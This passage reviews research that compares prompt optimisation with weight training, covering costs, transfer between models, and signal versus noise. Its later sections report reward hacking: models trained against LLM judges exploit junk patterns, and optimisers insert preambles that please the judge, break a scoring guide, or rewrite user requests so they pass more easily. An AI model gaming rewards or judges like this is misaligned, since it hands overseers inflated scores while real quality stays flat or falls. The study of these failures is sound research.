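Two members of the GEPA team, Lakshya Agrawal and Matei Zaharia, also worked on Fast-Slow Training (FST), which updates prompts and weights together. In the later FST paper, Tiwari and colleagues write that prompt optimisation "cannot by itself typically match the performance gains available through updating LLM parameters". This seems to conflict with the claim in the GEPA paper's title that prompt evolution can outperform reinforcement learning.

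Training length partly explains the difference. Tiwari and colleagues ran reinforcement learning until accuracy stopped rising or for 1,500 steps. On HoVer-hard, the estimated ceiling for reinforcement learning was 17.3%, while an evolved prompt with the original weights reached 10.6%. GEPA's result on the ordinary HoVer task was the reverse. The comparison is rough, because the 17.3% comes from a fitted curve and FST evolved the prompt alongside changing weights, not for the original model. On mathematics, the contribution of the weight changes was much clearer, as they accounted for almost all of the rise in accuracy from 20.0% to 47.2%.

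Both papers' results make sense if prompt optimisation improves performance quickly and then levels off, while fine-tuning improves it slowly but for longer. One sentence in a prompt can change how a model approaches every question, whereas a training step usually makes only a small change to the model's output probabilities. Prompt optimisation may therefore be ahead after a few thousand rollouts, but fine-tuning may overtake it after many more.

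Training is especially slow to start when the model almost never succeeds. Tiwari and colleagues tested this with an artificial task, finding a path between two points in a network. Reinforcement learning alone scored near zero for about 250 steps, while FST began improving after about 50. FST's feedback showed where each path had gone wrong. The prompt search used this feedback to find instructions that produced a few correct answers, which training could then reinforce.

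Zhou and Cheng (2026), in *Explore More, Validate Less*, compared prompt search with DPO, which trains the weights on pairs of better and worse answers. Their search method builds a pool of 100 prompts using only small tests, then scores 20 of them on the full validation set. The five benchmarks have verifiable rewards and cover graduate-level questions, mathematics, instruction-following, hard reasoning puzzles and HotpotQA. The table gives average scores.

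| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt | 19.41 | 41.38 |
| DPO | 21.01 | 39.99 |
| GEPA | 21.29 | 43.02 |
| Zhou and Cheng's search | 22.80 | 45.68 |

The new search beat DPO in nine of the ten model-benchmark pairs. DPO improved on the starting prompt in only three pairs, and it lowered Qwen's average.

But DPO had much less data. It sampled four answers to each training question, or at most 600 per benchmark. The prompt search scored 6,000 answers on the validation set alone for every benchmark except mathematics, where the set was smaller. Some of DPO's 600 answers were probably useless. If each pair had to contain a right answer and a wrong one, a question would supply no pair when the model got it right all four times or wrong all four times. Llama solved only 9.3% of the reasoning puzzles, and at that rate fewer than a third of the questions would be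 expected to supply a pair. DPO also didn't use the validation set to decide when to stop. Zhou and Cheng acknowledge that they did not match the resources each method used, so their result is mainly evidence that a thorough prompt search works better than a light DPO run.

### Searching with fewer rollouts

If GEPA uses most of its rollouts for validation, a search can use fewer rollouts by validating less. Zhou and Cheng's method needed a third fewer validation rollouts than GEPA and scored higher on average. ReAPO has no separate validation set and needed 2.5 to 7.8 times fewer total rollouts than GEPA, with similar scores on most tasks.

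Singh, Gautam and colleagues (2026) removed the search loop in *Coding Agents are Strong Prompt Optimizers*. They gave Claude Code, an AI programming agent, a file of 35 to 50 recorded attempts at a task and asked it to write instructions that would help a future model do better. Claude Code wrote programs to count errors across the whole file, then read the attempts that looked most informative. On one customer-service task, it found that 123 of 284 calls to a lookup tool were exact duplicates. GEPA reads only a few attempts at a time, so it could easily miss how common such a problem is.

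The table shows the percentage of tasks that GPT-5.4 mini completed with each prompt. In the last column, GEPA also had a separate validation set.

| Task | Starting prompt | Coding agent | GEPA, same data | GEPA, extra data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated household tasks | 56.7 | 83.3 | 74.0 | not tested |
| Retail customer service | 32.5 | 40.0 | 39.2 | 46.7 |
| Telecom customer service | 19.2 | 39.2 | 17.5 | 15.8 |
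| Spreadsheets | 39.3 | 51.3 | 60.7 | 56.7 |

The coding agent's lead on the telecom task is large, but the retail difference between it and GEPA on the same data is too small to be meaningful with only 40 or 50 tasks per test. GEPA was also limited to 120 rollouts, compared with at least 1,839 in its original tests. Singh and colleagues extended the telecom search to 240 rollouts, but it produced the same prompt.

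The coding agent's prompts cost about $1.60 each, or $6.40 over the four tasks. The paper describes this as 22 times cheaper than search, but that comparison is with SkillOpt, which cost $142.50 over the same tasks. GEPA cost $8.40. The coding agent's figures leave out the cost of recording the attempts, though a company with a system already in use may have those recordings for free.

*FAPO* (2026) also uses Claude Code to run the optimisation, but in a loop. It beat GEPA in 15 of 18 comparisons, and its average gain over GEPA across all 18 was 14.1 points. Some of that gain came from changes to the surrounding system, such as adding or rearranging steps. It won 9 of the 12 comparisons in which it could change only prompts. A coding agent may therefore be most useful when more than the prompt needs fixing.

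### What the optimisation costs

Dumitrescu and colleagues calculated that, at October 2026 prices, GEPA's searches with GPT-4.1 mini would cost a total of $64.50 for all six tasks, compared with $17.40 for ReAPO. When GPT-5 wrote the revisions, the searches took 20.5 hours with GEPA and 5.3 hours with ReAPO.

The number of rollouts did not predict cost well. GEPA's most expensive task was AIME, at $17.70 for 1,839 rollouts, because the model wrote long solutions. HotpotQA needed 6,871 rollouts but cost $13.90. At these rates, 24,000 rollouts would cost about $49 on HotpotQA and $231 on AIME. For a task with short answers, saving thousands of rollouts may save less money than an engineer earns in an hour. Using fewer rollouts matters far more if each one takes a coding agent an hour, or if a person has to judge every result.

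Once a reward model has been trained, scoring answers with it takes little compute, so most of the saving would be in generating answers. Both methods would need the same human preferences to train the reward model, unless a suitable one is already available.

GRPO needs computing power to train the model as well as to generate answers. Agrawal and colleagues trained with LoRA on one 80 GB GPU and used separate GPUs to generate the rollouts. Prompt search also needs GPUs if the developer runs the model locally. In Zhou and Cheng's tests on A100 GPUs, 20 rounds of GEPA took between 45 minutes and nearly seven and a half hours, depending on the model and task.

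### What each request costs

Optimisation is a one-off expense, but an optimised prompt adds to the cost of every request. Searches often make prompts longer by adding a new rule for each failure. *ESPO* (2026) calls this "prompt bloat" and avoids it by grouping errors before revising the prompt. Its prompts were 47% shorter than GEPA's and scored higher on average over seven benchmarks, 74.67% against 70.91%.

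A cheaper search can also produce a longer prompt. *Optimize Cheap, Deploy Strong* (2026) compares prompts found with a cheap model to prompts found with the stronger model that will use them. In one example, both prompts described the same basic procedure for following instructions, but the one from the cheap search took 2,421 tokens and the other took 1,522. Across 52 such pairs, prompts from the cheap search were typically 29% longer.

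An optimised prompt can also reduce costs by shortening the model's output. Singh and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 mini with its reasoning mode off, which saves the tokens it would use to reason before answering. On the household tasks, the coding agent's prompt raised its success rate to 83.3%, compared with 71.3% with reasoning on and the original prompt. It also used about 800 tokens per attempt instead of 3,700. On the telecom and spreadsheet tasks, however, reasoning still gave better results.

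To see when a long prompt becomes more expensive than training, let $T$ be the cost of training, $S$ the cost of prompt search, $L$ the number of tokens the prompt adds and $c$ the price of an input token. If both methods produce equally good answers and the models otherwise cost the same to run, training becomes cheaper after

$$N=\frac{T-S}{cL}$$

requests.

Suppose training costs $500. GEPA's prompt search on IFBench cost $5.70, but a longer prompt also adds to the cost of every request. At GPT-4.1 mini's October 2026 list price of $0.40 per million input tokens, a prompt of 1,522 tokens adds $0.61 per thousand requests, so training would become cheaper overall than prompt search after about 810,000 requests. Because the prompt is the same every time, the provider can store its processed form and charge the cached rate of $0.10 per million tokens. That lowers the added cost to $0.15 per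 thousand requests and raises the break-even point to 3.2 million requests. A rewriter would benefit less from caching because it produces a new prompt for each request.

The break-even point may come even later if the trained model has to run on a rented GPU. At an assumed $2 an hour, one GPU costs $1,440 for 30 days, whether or not anyone uses it. With the cached prompt and an output price of $1.60 per million tokens, GPT-4.1 mini would handle a request with 300 input tokens and a 300-token answer for about $0.00075. If that is a typical request, the rented GPU would be cheaper only above 1.9 million requests a month, even before counting the cost of training. A company that already runs its own model would not have this extra cost.

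These calculations assume that both methods are equally accurate, but a difference in accuracy often matters more than the length of the prompt. If each wrong answer costs ten cents to fix, one percentage point of accuracy is worth $1 per thousand requests, which is more than the 1,522-token prompt costs even without caching. A developer should therefore compare the methods' accuracy before worrying much about tokens.

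### When the model changes

A company may replace its language model every few months. LoRA weights fit only the model they were trained for, so the company has to train new ones each time, although it can reuse the training data and any reward model. A prompt will run on the new model and often still helps.

The prompts that GEPA found with Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 mini's average score by 9 points. About half of that gain came from HotpotQA, where the score rose by nearly 28 points. The other five tasks gained an average of 5.3 points. On HoVer, the prompts from Qwen scored 54.67, compared with 51.67 for those GEPA had optimised for GPT-4.1 mini itself.

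Dumitrescu and colleagues tested the opposite direction by moving prompts from GPT-4.1 mini to Qwen3.5 9B. GEPA's HoVer prompts raised Qwen's score from 36.9% to 49.9%, while a new search on Qwen reached 57.3%, so reusing the old prompts gave about two-thirds of the available gain without a new search. ReAPO's AIME prompt gave a much smaller share, raising the score from 63.0% with the starting prompt to 65.0%, compared with 72.0% after a new search.

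A model given a transferred prompt can leak much more private information with only a small drop in the combined score. With GEPA's prompt for the privacy task, PUPA, GPT-4.1 mini leaked 6.1% of the user's private information to the outside model, while Qwen3.5 9B leaked 13.1%. Qwen's answers were slightly better, so the combined score fell only from 93.0% to 90.5%.

ReAPO's prompt had the opposite result, with leaks falling from 11.1% on GPT-4.1 mini to 3.9% on Qwen. Dumitrescu and colleagues think this is because the prompt kept the privacy rule separate from the instructions for a helpful answer. GEPA's prompt mixed the two and left the model to balance them, which GPT-4.1 mini happened to do better than Qwen.

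Prompts can also fail on new kinds of request, even if the model stays the same. In one IFBench run in *Optimize Cheap, Deploy Strong*, a prompt scored 94.7% on the validation set but 64.8% on the test set. Like a trained model, a prompt needs to be tested on the kinds of request it will be used for.

Frequent model changes also leave less time for training to pay for itself. If a company replaces its model every six months and retrains each time, it would need about 4,500 requests a day to recover the cost of the $500 training run in the example before the next replacement, assuming it would otherwise pay full price for the prompt. With caching, it would need about 18,000.

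## When can a reward tell a good prompt from a bad one?

A prompt search keeps the prompts with the highest scores. A prompt may score higher than another because it is better, or because the model happened to give better answers when the search tested it. Gao and colleagues separated these two causes mathematically and used the result to explain why prompt optimisation works on some tasks and stalls on others. Their method, *p1*, trains a model to write one system prompt for a whole task. They used a verifiable reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

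### Signal and noise

Suppose a search compares $N$ prompts on one question and samples $M$ answers with each. Prompt $n$ has a true success rate of $p_n$, and $\hat r_n$ is the share of its $M$ answers that are correct. On average, the variance of these shares across the prompts is the sum of two terms:

$$\text{noise}=\Big(1-\frac1N\Big)\,\frac{1}{NM}\sum_n p_n(1-p_n),\qquad \text{signal}=\frac1N\sum_n (p_n-\bar p)^2,$$

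where $\bar p$ is the average of the true success rates. The noise comes from the randomness of the answers and shrinks as $M$ grows. The signal comes from real differences between the prompts and doesn't depend on $M$.

If two prompts have success rates of 0.5 and 0.6 and each produces eight answers, the noise is ¼ × (0.25 + 0.24)/8, or about 0.015, and the signal is 0.05², or 0.0025. The better prompt gets more answers right 56% of the time, the two tie 18% of the time, and the worse prompt does better the rest of the time. It takes 49 answers per prompt to reduce the noise to the level of the signal, and even then the worse prompt matches or beats the better one about 18% of the time.

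When two prompts have success rates of 0.3 and 0.8, eight answers are plenty to tell them apart. The signal is 0.0625 and the noise is about 0.012, and the better prompt scores higher 97% of the time.

Gao and colleagues measured the signal and the noise for 16 prompts written by Qwen3 4B, sampling 128 answers to each question with each prompt. The signal was larger than the noise on training questions for IFBench, the instruction-following benchmark, but smaller on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition. They then trained the same model to write better prompts, sampling only one or two answers per question because each training step was already slow. The training reward rose steadily on IFBench and stayed flat on AIME. Test accuracy rose from 35.0% to 39.5% on IFBench, but only from 47.0% to 47.2% on AIME 2025. GEPA scored about the same, with 39.1% on IFBench and 46.9% on AIME 2025.

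### Why more questions can weaken the signal

More training questions normally make a comparison between prompts more reliable. With $K$ questions and $M$ answers to each, the noise falls in proportion to $1/(KM)$, but the signal can also fall because a prompt that helps on one question may hurt on another.

Suppose prompt A succeeds 80% of the time on one question and 30% on a second, while prompt B does the reverse. Either question alone gives a signal of 0.0625. Over both questions, each prompt averages 55%, so the signal is zero and sampling more answers would not show a difference between them.

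When Gao and colleagues increased the number of questions, the signal fell on both benchmarks. On AIME it fell faster than the noise, even though they sampled just as many answers to each question. On IFBench the two fell at the same rate. The researchers conclude that IFBench is more homogeneous, meaning that a prompt that works on one question tends to work on others. Their formula supports a weaker conclusion. If good prompts helped on every question, the signal would hold steady while the noise fell. The signal-to-noise ratio would stay constant, as it did on IFBench, if a prompt's advantage on one question were unrelated, on average, to its advantage on another. AIME's falling ratio suggests that gains on some questions came with losses on others.

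The team also optimised a separate prompt for each of ten AIME questions, with 32 answers per prompt. The reward rose most on the questions with the largest signal. Optimisation therefore worked on some AIME questions individually, although training on all 30 together made no progress.

### Two questions instead of thirty

This led to *p1*, which trains on only the most informative questions. It tries a set of prompts on every question, calculates the total variance for each pair of questions, subtracts the estimated noise, and keeps the pair with the largest remainder. Without the subtraction, it would tend to pick questions with success rates near 50%, where the noise is greatest.

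The table gives Qwen3 4B's accuracy on four competitions after optimisation on AIME 2024. HMMT is the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament.

| Training questions | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | HMMT Nov 2025 | HMMT Feb 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 47.0 | 54.4 | 40.7 | 27.9 |
| All 30 | 47.2 | 54.6 | 40.3 | 27.0 |
| Best pair | 54.0 | 62.2 | 45.4 | 29.4 |
| Another high-ranking pair | 50.1 | 57.2 | 42.3 | 28.3 |
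| A single question | 45.0 | 51.3 | 38.6 | 26.1 |
| GEPA, all 30 | 46.9 | 54.2 | 40.6 | 27.1 |

The prompt from the best pair contains almost no mathematics. It tells the model to write out its raw thoughts before answering, including dead ends, doubts and backtracking. GEPA's prompt includes advice on particular kinds of problem and a worked training question about line segments. It ends with the instruction "Final answer must be 23", which was the answer to that training question.

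This result may not be typical. On the smaller Qwen3 1.7B, the best pair raised AIME 2025 accuracy only from 35.6% to 37.0%. That model was already set to reason at length before answering, so an instruction to think aloud may have helped less. The selection step also takes a lot of computation. Testing 16 prompts, with 128 answers per prompt to each of 30 questions, would require 61,440 answers before optimisation began.

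Giving GEPA the best pair of questions didn't help. Accuracy was 46.7% when GEPA reflected on the pair and selected prompts using 28 questions, and 46.4% when it reflected on the 28 and selected using the pair. Neither test used the pair for both reflection and selection, so noise or conflicting questions could still have interfered with one of these steps.

On IFBench, where the full training set already had a usable signal, removing questions lowered accuracy from 39.5% with all 64 questions to 37.4% with 16, 35.7% with four and 35.4% with one. The training reward improved more with each cut, a clear sign of overfitting.

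### Which failures one prompt can fix

A benchmark's name is a poor guide to whether prompting will help. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues, 2026) reports gains in mathematics and none on HotpotQA, the opposite of the pattern in GEPA's original tests. The paper compares GEPA with SkillOpt, which edits an instruction document and accepts an edit only if it raises the score on a selection set. Both methods started from a one-line prompt or skill, and Claude Opus 4.8 proposed the revisions.

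The verifiable rewards were word overlap with the reference answer on HotpotQA and exact match on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. The table shows the change from the one-line prompt on 500 HotpotQA questions and 250 mathematics problems. The *p*-value is the probability of a change at least this large if the new prompt made no real difference. The researchers adjusted these values because making eight comparisons increases the probability that at least one will look significant by chance.

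| Task and model | GEPA, points | Adjusted *p* | SkillOpt, points | Adjusted *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, DeepSeek V4 Flash | −0.6 | 1.00 | −6.2 | 0.0008 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen3.8 27B | 0.0 | 1.00 | −3.2 | 0.0024 |
| MATH-500, DeepSeek V4 Flash | +5.6 | 0.024 | +0.4 | 1.00 |
| MATH-500, Qwen3.8 27B | +7.6 | 0.0014 | +3.6 | 0.19 |

GEPA's gains in mathematics and SkillOpt's losses on HotpotQA are too large for the choice of test questions to explain. However, the *p*-values do not account for randomness in the search, and the main results come from one search per combination of model, task and method.

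The HotpotQA result probably differs from GEPA's original 20-point gain because the task was different. In the original task, a system had to search for documents, and GEPA found instructions that improved the search. Here the model received ten paragraphs that already included the two it needed.

The individual answers reconcile the mathematics gain with the failure on AIME. With GEPA's prompt, DeepSeek got 18 problems right that it had previously got wrong, and got four wrong that it had previously got right. In 12 of the 18, the model had originally used up its 4,096-token limit without giving an answer. In the other six, its answer had been equivalent to the correct one but in the wrong format. Giummarra and colleagues found no case in which the prompt had corrected visibly faulty reasoning. An instruction to output only the final answer, in the expected form, could fix many of these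 failures at once, but no comparable instruction emerged from the full AIME set.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip*, reached a similar conclusion about open-ended tasks, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 as an LLM judge. They ran six search methods on four tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5, and 49% of the 72 runs scored below the starting prompt. On one task, however, all six methods improved the average score, by up to 6.8 points. That task required a structured assessment in JSON, a standard data format, which Haiku could write, though it wrote ordinary prose by default. On the other three tasks, no method gained more than 1.1 points.

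Some failures can't be fixed by rewording the prompt. When Yang and Li (2026), in *Compile as Hypothesis*, limited a model's output to 150 tokens, all six approaches they tried stayed at the bottom of the scale. If every prompt gets the same score, the reward can't distinguish a good one from a bad one. DeepSeek's 4,096-token limit was different, because a prompt could shorten the answers enough to fit. Yang and Li also ran GEPA on difficult graduate-level science questions, and it went through 28 rounds without accepting a revision. They attribute this to missing knowledge, which a prompt could supply only if the optimiser had it. Many of their other tests used only 20 questions, too few to rule out modest gains.

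### How a useless prompt can win

Noise does more damage when a search tries many prompts, because the winner is likely to be one that got lucky. Giummarra and colleagues estimate the apparent gain of the best of $k$ prompts, when none is truly better than the original, as roughly

$$\frac{\sigma_\Delta}{\sqrt n}\sqrt{2\ln k},$$

where $n$ is the number of selection questions and $\sigma_\Delta$ is the standard deviation of the per-question differences between the new prompt and the old one. For SkillOpt's 20 edits on DeepSeek's mathematics problems, with 50 selection questions, this gives 8.3 points. A simulation put the typical figure lower, at 6.2. SkillOpt's real gain on the selection set was 6.0 points, and on the test set it shrank to 0.4. GEPA also gained 6.0 points on its validation set, but it had fully scored only three prompts on 100 questions. Luck alone would have produced a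 gain above 4.9 only 5% of the time, and GEPA's gain held up on the test.

A prompt that scores much higher on the selection set can still do worse on the test set. On HotpotQA with Qwen, SkillOpt gained 15.6 points on the selection set but lost 3.2 on the test set.

This is a problem for the quick check that *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip* recommends before a full search. A developer writes 10 to 20 prompts, tries them on 20 questions, and continues only if the best one beats the original by more than 2 points. The check correctly identified the one promising task of the four. But if the difference between two prompts' scores varies by 20 points from question to question, the formula gives an apparent gain of about 11 points for the best of 20 useless prompts. A developer would need to retest the winner on new questions before trusting it.

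### What weight training learns from each question

Weight training has a similar problem, since GRPO gets no training signal from a group of answers with equal rewards. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) measures how much of a training set is useful by the share of questions whose answers don't all get the same reward. A group of eight answers has identical rewards less than 1% of the time when the success rate is 50%, but 66% of the time when it is 5%.

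GRPO learns from random variation between answers, which is noise to a prompt search. If a model solves a problem half the time whatever the prompt, the rewards on that problem can't be used to choose between prompts. But when GRPO samples a group of answers to the problem, it nearly always gets some right and some wrong, and it can make the right ones more likely.

In *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis (2026) describe the update to the model as a weighted sum of directions, one for each question. With right-or-wrong rewards, GRPO's effective weight for a question with success rate $p$ is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is largest at 50% and zero when the answers are all right or all wrong. They tested other weightings that still use questions where every answer is wrong, by making those answers less likely. On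 arithmetic puzzles that an untrained 3-billion-parameter model almost never solved, training with these weightings reached about 80% accuracy, compared with 74% for GRPO. The new weightings made no meaningful difference for models that had already learned to reason.

Training can teach a model to handle different questions differently because each question contributes its own direction to the weight update. These updates can still interfere, since all the questions share the same weights. In the earlier example, training could reinforce prompt A's approach on the first question and prompt B's on the second, whereas using either prompt for both questions gives an average of 55%. A shared prompt could in principle contain a rule for each kind of question. GEPA's AIME prompt had separate advice for games, statistics and geometry, but it did not raise accuracy.

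Rewriting each request avoids the conflict without changing the answering model's weights. In the example, a rewriter that always chose the better prompt would reach 80% on both questions. In *Learning to Ask May Be Better Than Learning to Answer*, a model trained with GRPO to write prompts for a frozen search agent developed different search strategies for different types of question. Its prompts raised the HotpotQA score by 11 points but had little effect on school mathematics.

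### What changes with a learned reward model

Learned reward models give finely graded scores, so groups with exactly equal rewards are rare, but very small differences can still slow training. Razin, Wang and colleagues prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) that policy gradient improves a model slowly if the reward model gives nearly equal scores to the model's likely answers, even if the reward model ranks every pair of answers correctly. The minimum training time is proportional to the reward variance to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance to one-eighth doubles the minimum time.

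In experiments with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, a reward with perfect rankings but low variance led to slower progress than less accurate reward models with higher variance. The initial variance correlated at 0.98 with the early gain in the proxy reward, and at 0.83 with the gain in true quality, as estimated by a stronger reward model.

GRPO can also magnify small differences in reward that are only errors, because it divides by the group's standard deviation. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) removed this division while training Llama 3.1 8B with a learned reward model, and the model's win rate on a chat benchmark judged by GPT-4o rose from 48.7% to 52.6%. Removing it had little effect with right-or-wrong rewards in mathematics.

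These experiments all concern weight training, and Gao and colleagues analysed only right-or-wrong rewards, so what follows about prompt search is an inference. Their proof also works for other rewards if we replace $p_n(1-p_n)$ with $v_n$, the variance of the scores that prompt $n$'s answers receive. Suppose two prompts have average scores of 0.8 and 0.9. If each prompt's scores have a standard deviation of 0.4, the signal equals the noise at 32 answers per prompt. If the standard deviation is 0.1, two answers per prompt are enough. Graded scores could therefore make a search easier or harder than pass-or-fail scores, depending on how much the scores for a single prompt's answers vary.

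Selecting questions as *p1* does would be riskier, because a reward model's scores may vary more on some requests than on others for reasons unrelated to quality, and the filter would tend to select those requests.

Averaging over more answers also removes only errors that vary from one answer to the next. If a reward model overrates long answers, a prompt that asks for them will consistently score higher, and that advantage counts as signal in the formula. Sampling more answers would then make the search more likely to pick the wrong prompt.

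## Which method exploits a reward's errors more?

A reward model that overrates long answers can mislead other methods as well as prompt search. Weight training can make the model wordy, and best-of-n can pick the wordiest sample. The proxy reward (the score being optimised) then rises faster than the quality it is meant to measure. Researchers call it overoptimisation or reward hacking when the proxy keeps rising while quality stalls or falls. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) finds reward hacking in RLHF, DPO and selection among samples.

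Write $\hat J(\pi)$ for a policy's average proxy reward and $J(\pi)$ for the average true quality of its answers. The clearest sign of overoptimisation is a step from $\pi_t$ to $\pi_{t+1}$ with

$$\hat J(\pi_{t+1})>\hat J(\pi_t)\quad\text{and}\quad J(\pi_{t+1})<J(\pi_t).$$

Wahi points out that this test misses some exploits, such as one that raises the proxy but leaves quality unchanged. Wahi therefore also tracks the proxy gap, $g(\pi)=\hat J(\pi)-J(\pi)$, which is meaningful only if $\hat J$ and $J$ are on the same scale.

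### Overoptimisation curves

Measuring true quality throughout a training run would take a huge number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a large reward model. They trained smaller reward models on its comparisons of 100,000 pairs of answers. They then optimised against a small reward model, using PPO or best-of-n, and measured true quality with the large one.

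With both methods, quality rose and then fell while the small model's score kept climbing. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fitted the change in quality:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how fast quality improves at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the reward model's errors reduce it. Each method has its own values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. If $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$ for best-of-n, quality peaks at $d=2.5$, which takes about 1,400 samples, and falls back to its starting level at $d=5$. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from results with up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted results with up to 60,000.

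Random error alone would not produce the fall. Suppose the proxy were true quality $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed. Each extra point of proxy reward would then bring, on average,

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

points of quality. With equal variances, half of every gain would be real, and quality would never decline. A decline needs something worse, such as errors that are concentrated among the highest-scoring answers.

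Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the answers and to make them worse. The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues compared them at equal proxy reward. Reinforcement learning had a larger gap between proxy reward and quality at first, but reached a higher peak in quality. The researchers concluded that KL divergence should not be used to compare how much different methods have optimised. This matters for prompt optimisation because its supporters often say that it moves the model less than fine-tuning does.

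Later work has added the amount of preference data to the picture. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on the improvement in true quality, which grows roughly in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\min(\log C,\;K)},$$

where $C$ is the number of comparisons behind the reward model and $K$ is the KL budget. Once $K$ passes $\log C$, moving further brings no more quality and risks exploiting errors. More data helps slowly. By this formula, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the attainable gain by only about 40%. Peak quality in their experiments followed the predicted curve closely, both for best-of-n and for an idealised version of RLHF. But a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the preferences, and the researchers did not train a policy.

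A more accurate reward model is not always safer to train against. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained models to write stories, using generative reward models that pick the better of two stories. Of these judges, those that reasoned before giving a verdict agreed with a large reference judge more often on a fixed test than those that answered at once. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the judges that answered at once led to better stories at the peak of training, as rated by the reference judge.

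One story-writing model trained with a reasoning judge reached an Elo rating (a score based on head-to-head comparisons) of 803, then fell to 501 as training continued. The same model reached 961 when trained with a judge of equal size that answered without reasoning first. The two judges were also trained by different methods, so reasoning itself may not explain the difference. The reference judge also answers without reasoning, so it might share errors with the smaller judges that do the same. A limited check with another judge was inconclusive.

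### Which flaw training finds first

A reward can have many flaws, and training may never expose most of them. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict which flaw a model would exploit first. They used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, with an LLM judge comparing each answer to the correct one. LLM judges sometimes accept answers that contain no mathematics, such as a lone bracket or the words "Thought process:".

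Training can reinforce one of these patterns only if the model produces it and the judge accepts it. The researchers therefore multiplied the two rates to get what they call exposure:

$$\text{exposure}=\text{how often the model produces the pattern}\times\text{how often the judge wrongly accepts it}.$$

Suppose the model writes pattern A in 2% of its answers and pattern B in 1%, and the judge accepts A 60% of the time and B 90% of the time. In a training step with 256 answers, A receives about 3.1 rewards on average and B about 2.3. The model should learn A first, although B fools the judge more reliably.

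The model learned to exploit the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs, which used seven judges. The prediction held in all 12. The pattern that the judge accepted most often came first in only 6 of them, and the pattern that the model produced most often came first in only 2.

Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. GRPO gives rare successes a larger advantage, so an accepted exploit on a hard problem got about 2.6 times the advantage of one on an easy problem.

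Exposure predicts only the first exploit, because training changes how often the model produces each pattern. In four extra runs, the first exploit was a pattern the judge accepted less often than its rival, but the rival had replaced it by the end of three of those runs. Fixing one flaw may also just lead the model to exploit another. When Lyu and colleagues made the judge reject the winning pattern in two earlier runs, the model found another, only 10 or 20 steps later than it had found the first.

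These experiments made exploitation easier than usual. The original model produced such patterns only 19 times in 174,760 answers, so the researchers added them to its fine-tuning data. They also trained without a KL penalty. The results are therefore good evidence about which flaw a model learns to exploit first, but not about how often this would usually happen.

Prompt search probably depends less than fine-tuning on what the answering model already does, since one instruction can make a rare kind of answer common. The risk of exploiting a flaw in the reward would then depend on how likely the optimiser is to write an instruction that triggers it. Lyu and colleagues did not study this.

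### Prompts that please the judge

Prompt searches have found such instructions in practice. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of automatic prompt optimisation in a production system that mostly reviewed contracts. An LLM judge checked whether the system's explanation of a problem agreed with a human reviewer's. The optimiser changed the prompt so that every explanation began with a standard preamble full of terms the judge weighted heavily. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision in finding the problems did not change.

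Most of Wahi's test sets had fewer than 20 cases, and each figure comes from one run. But rerunning an unchanged test usually changed the result by no more than one case, so chance is unlikely to explain a rise of 57 points.

Errors elsewhere in the scoring process also led to bad prompts. In one case, a software bug had labelled an agreement without the required tax clauses as compliant. The optimiser treated the system's correct objection as a mistake and removed the tax rules from the prompt. In another case, the optimiser was revising the instructions of a judge that rated code from 1 to 5, and it replaced the entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The scoring program could no longer read the judge's replies and recorded a 3 each time. Those 3s were closer to the reference ratings than the judge's real scores had been, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the optimiser selected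 the broken prompt.

The choice of search method can affect how often this happens. *PrefPO* (Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari, 2026) describes a search that uses comparisons, as RLHF does, but has no reward model. In each round, the search takes two prompts from a pool, and the answering model responds to both. An LLM judge, which doesn't see the prompts, compares the responses against written criteria and explains its choice. A language model then uses the explanation to rewrite the losing prompt, and the new version joins the pool.

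Singhal and colleagues compared PrefPO with TextGrad, which revises a prompt repeatedly in response to written criticism. They used 148 requests with requirements that a program can check, such as a minimum number of sentences. Both methods optimised each request separately and kept the version that passed most often in 20 tries. Some of the resulting prompts changed the task to make passing easier, which the researchers call prompt hacking. For example, one request for at least 50 sentences became a request for exactly 65, and others banned words that the user had not mentioned.

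| Prompts | Flagged as hacking | Length relative to the original | Requests passed in all 20 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12.8% | 1 | – |
| TextGrad | 86% | 14.7 | 84.5% |
| PrefPO | 37% | 4.7 | 82.4% |
| PrefPO, told to make minimal changes | 31% | 2.2 | 75.7% |

PrefPO passed nearly as many requests as TextGrad with less than half the hacking. The LLM judge that flagged hacking also flagged about one in eight of the original prompts, which no optimiser had touched, so the difference between the methods is more trustworthy than either method's hacking rate. Singhal and colleagues suggest that comparisons lead to more cautious edits than open-ended criticism, and that bad changes build up less when the search rewrites only the losing prompt, but they did not test these explanations separately. Their experiments compared two ways of searching for prompts and included no weight-trained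 model, so they do not show whether optimising prompts exploits a reward's errors more than training weights does.

### Comparing the methods directly

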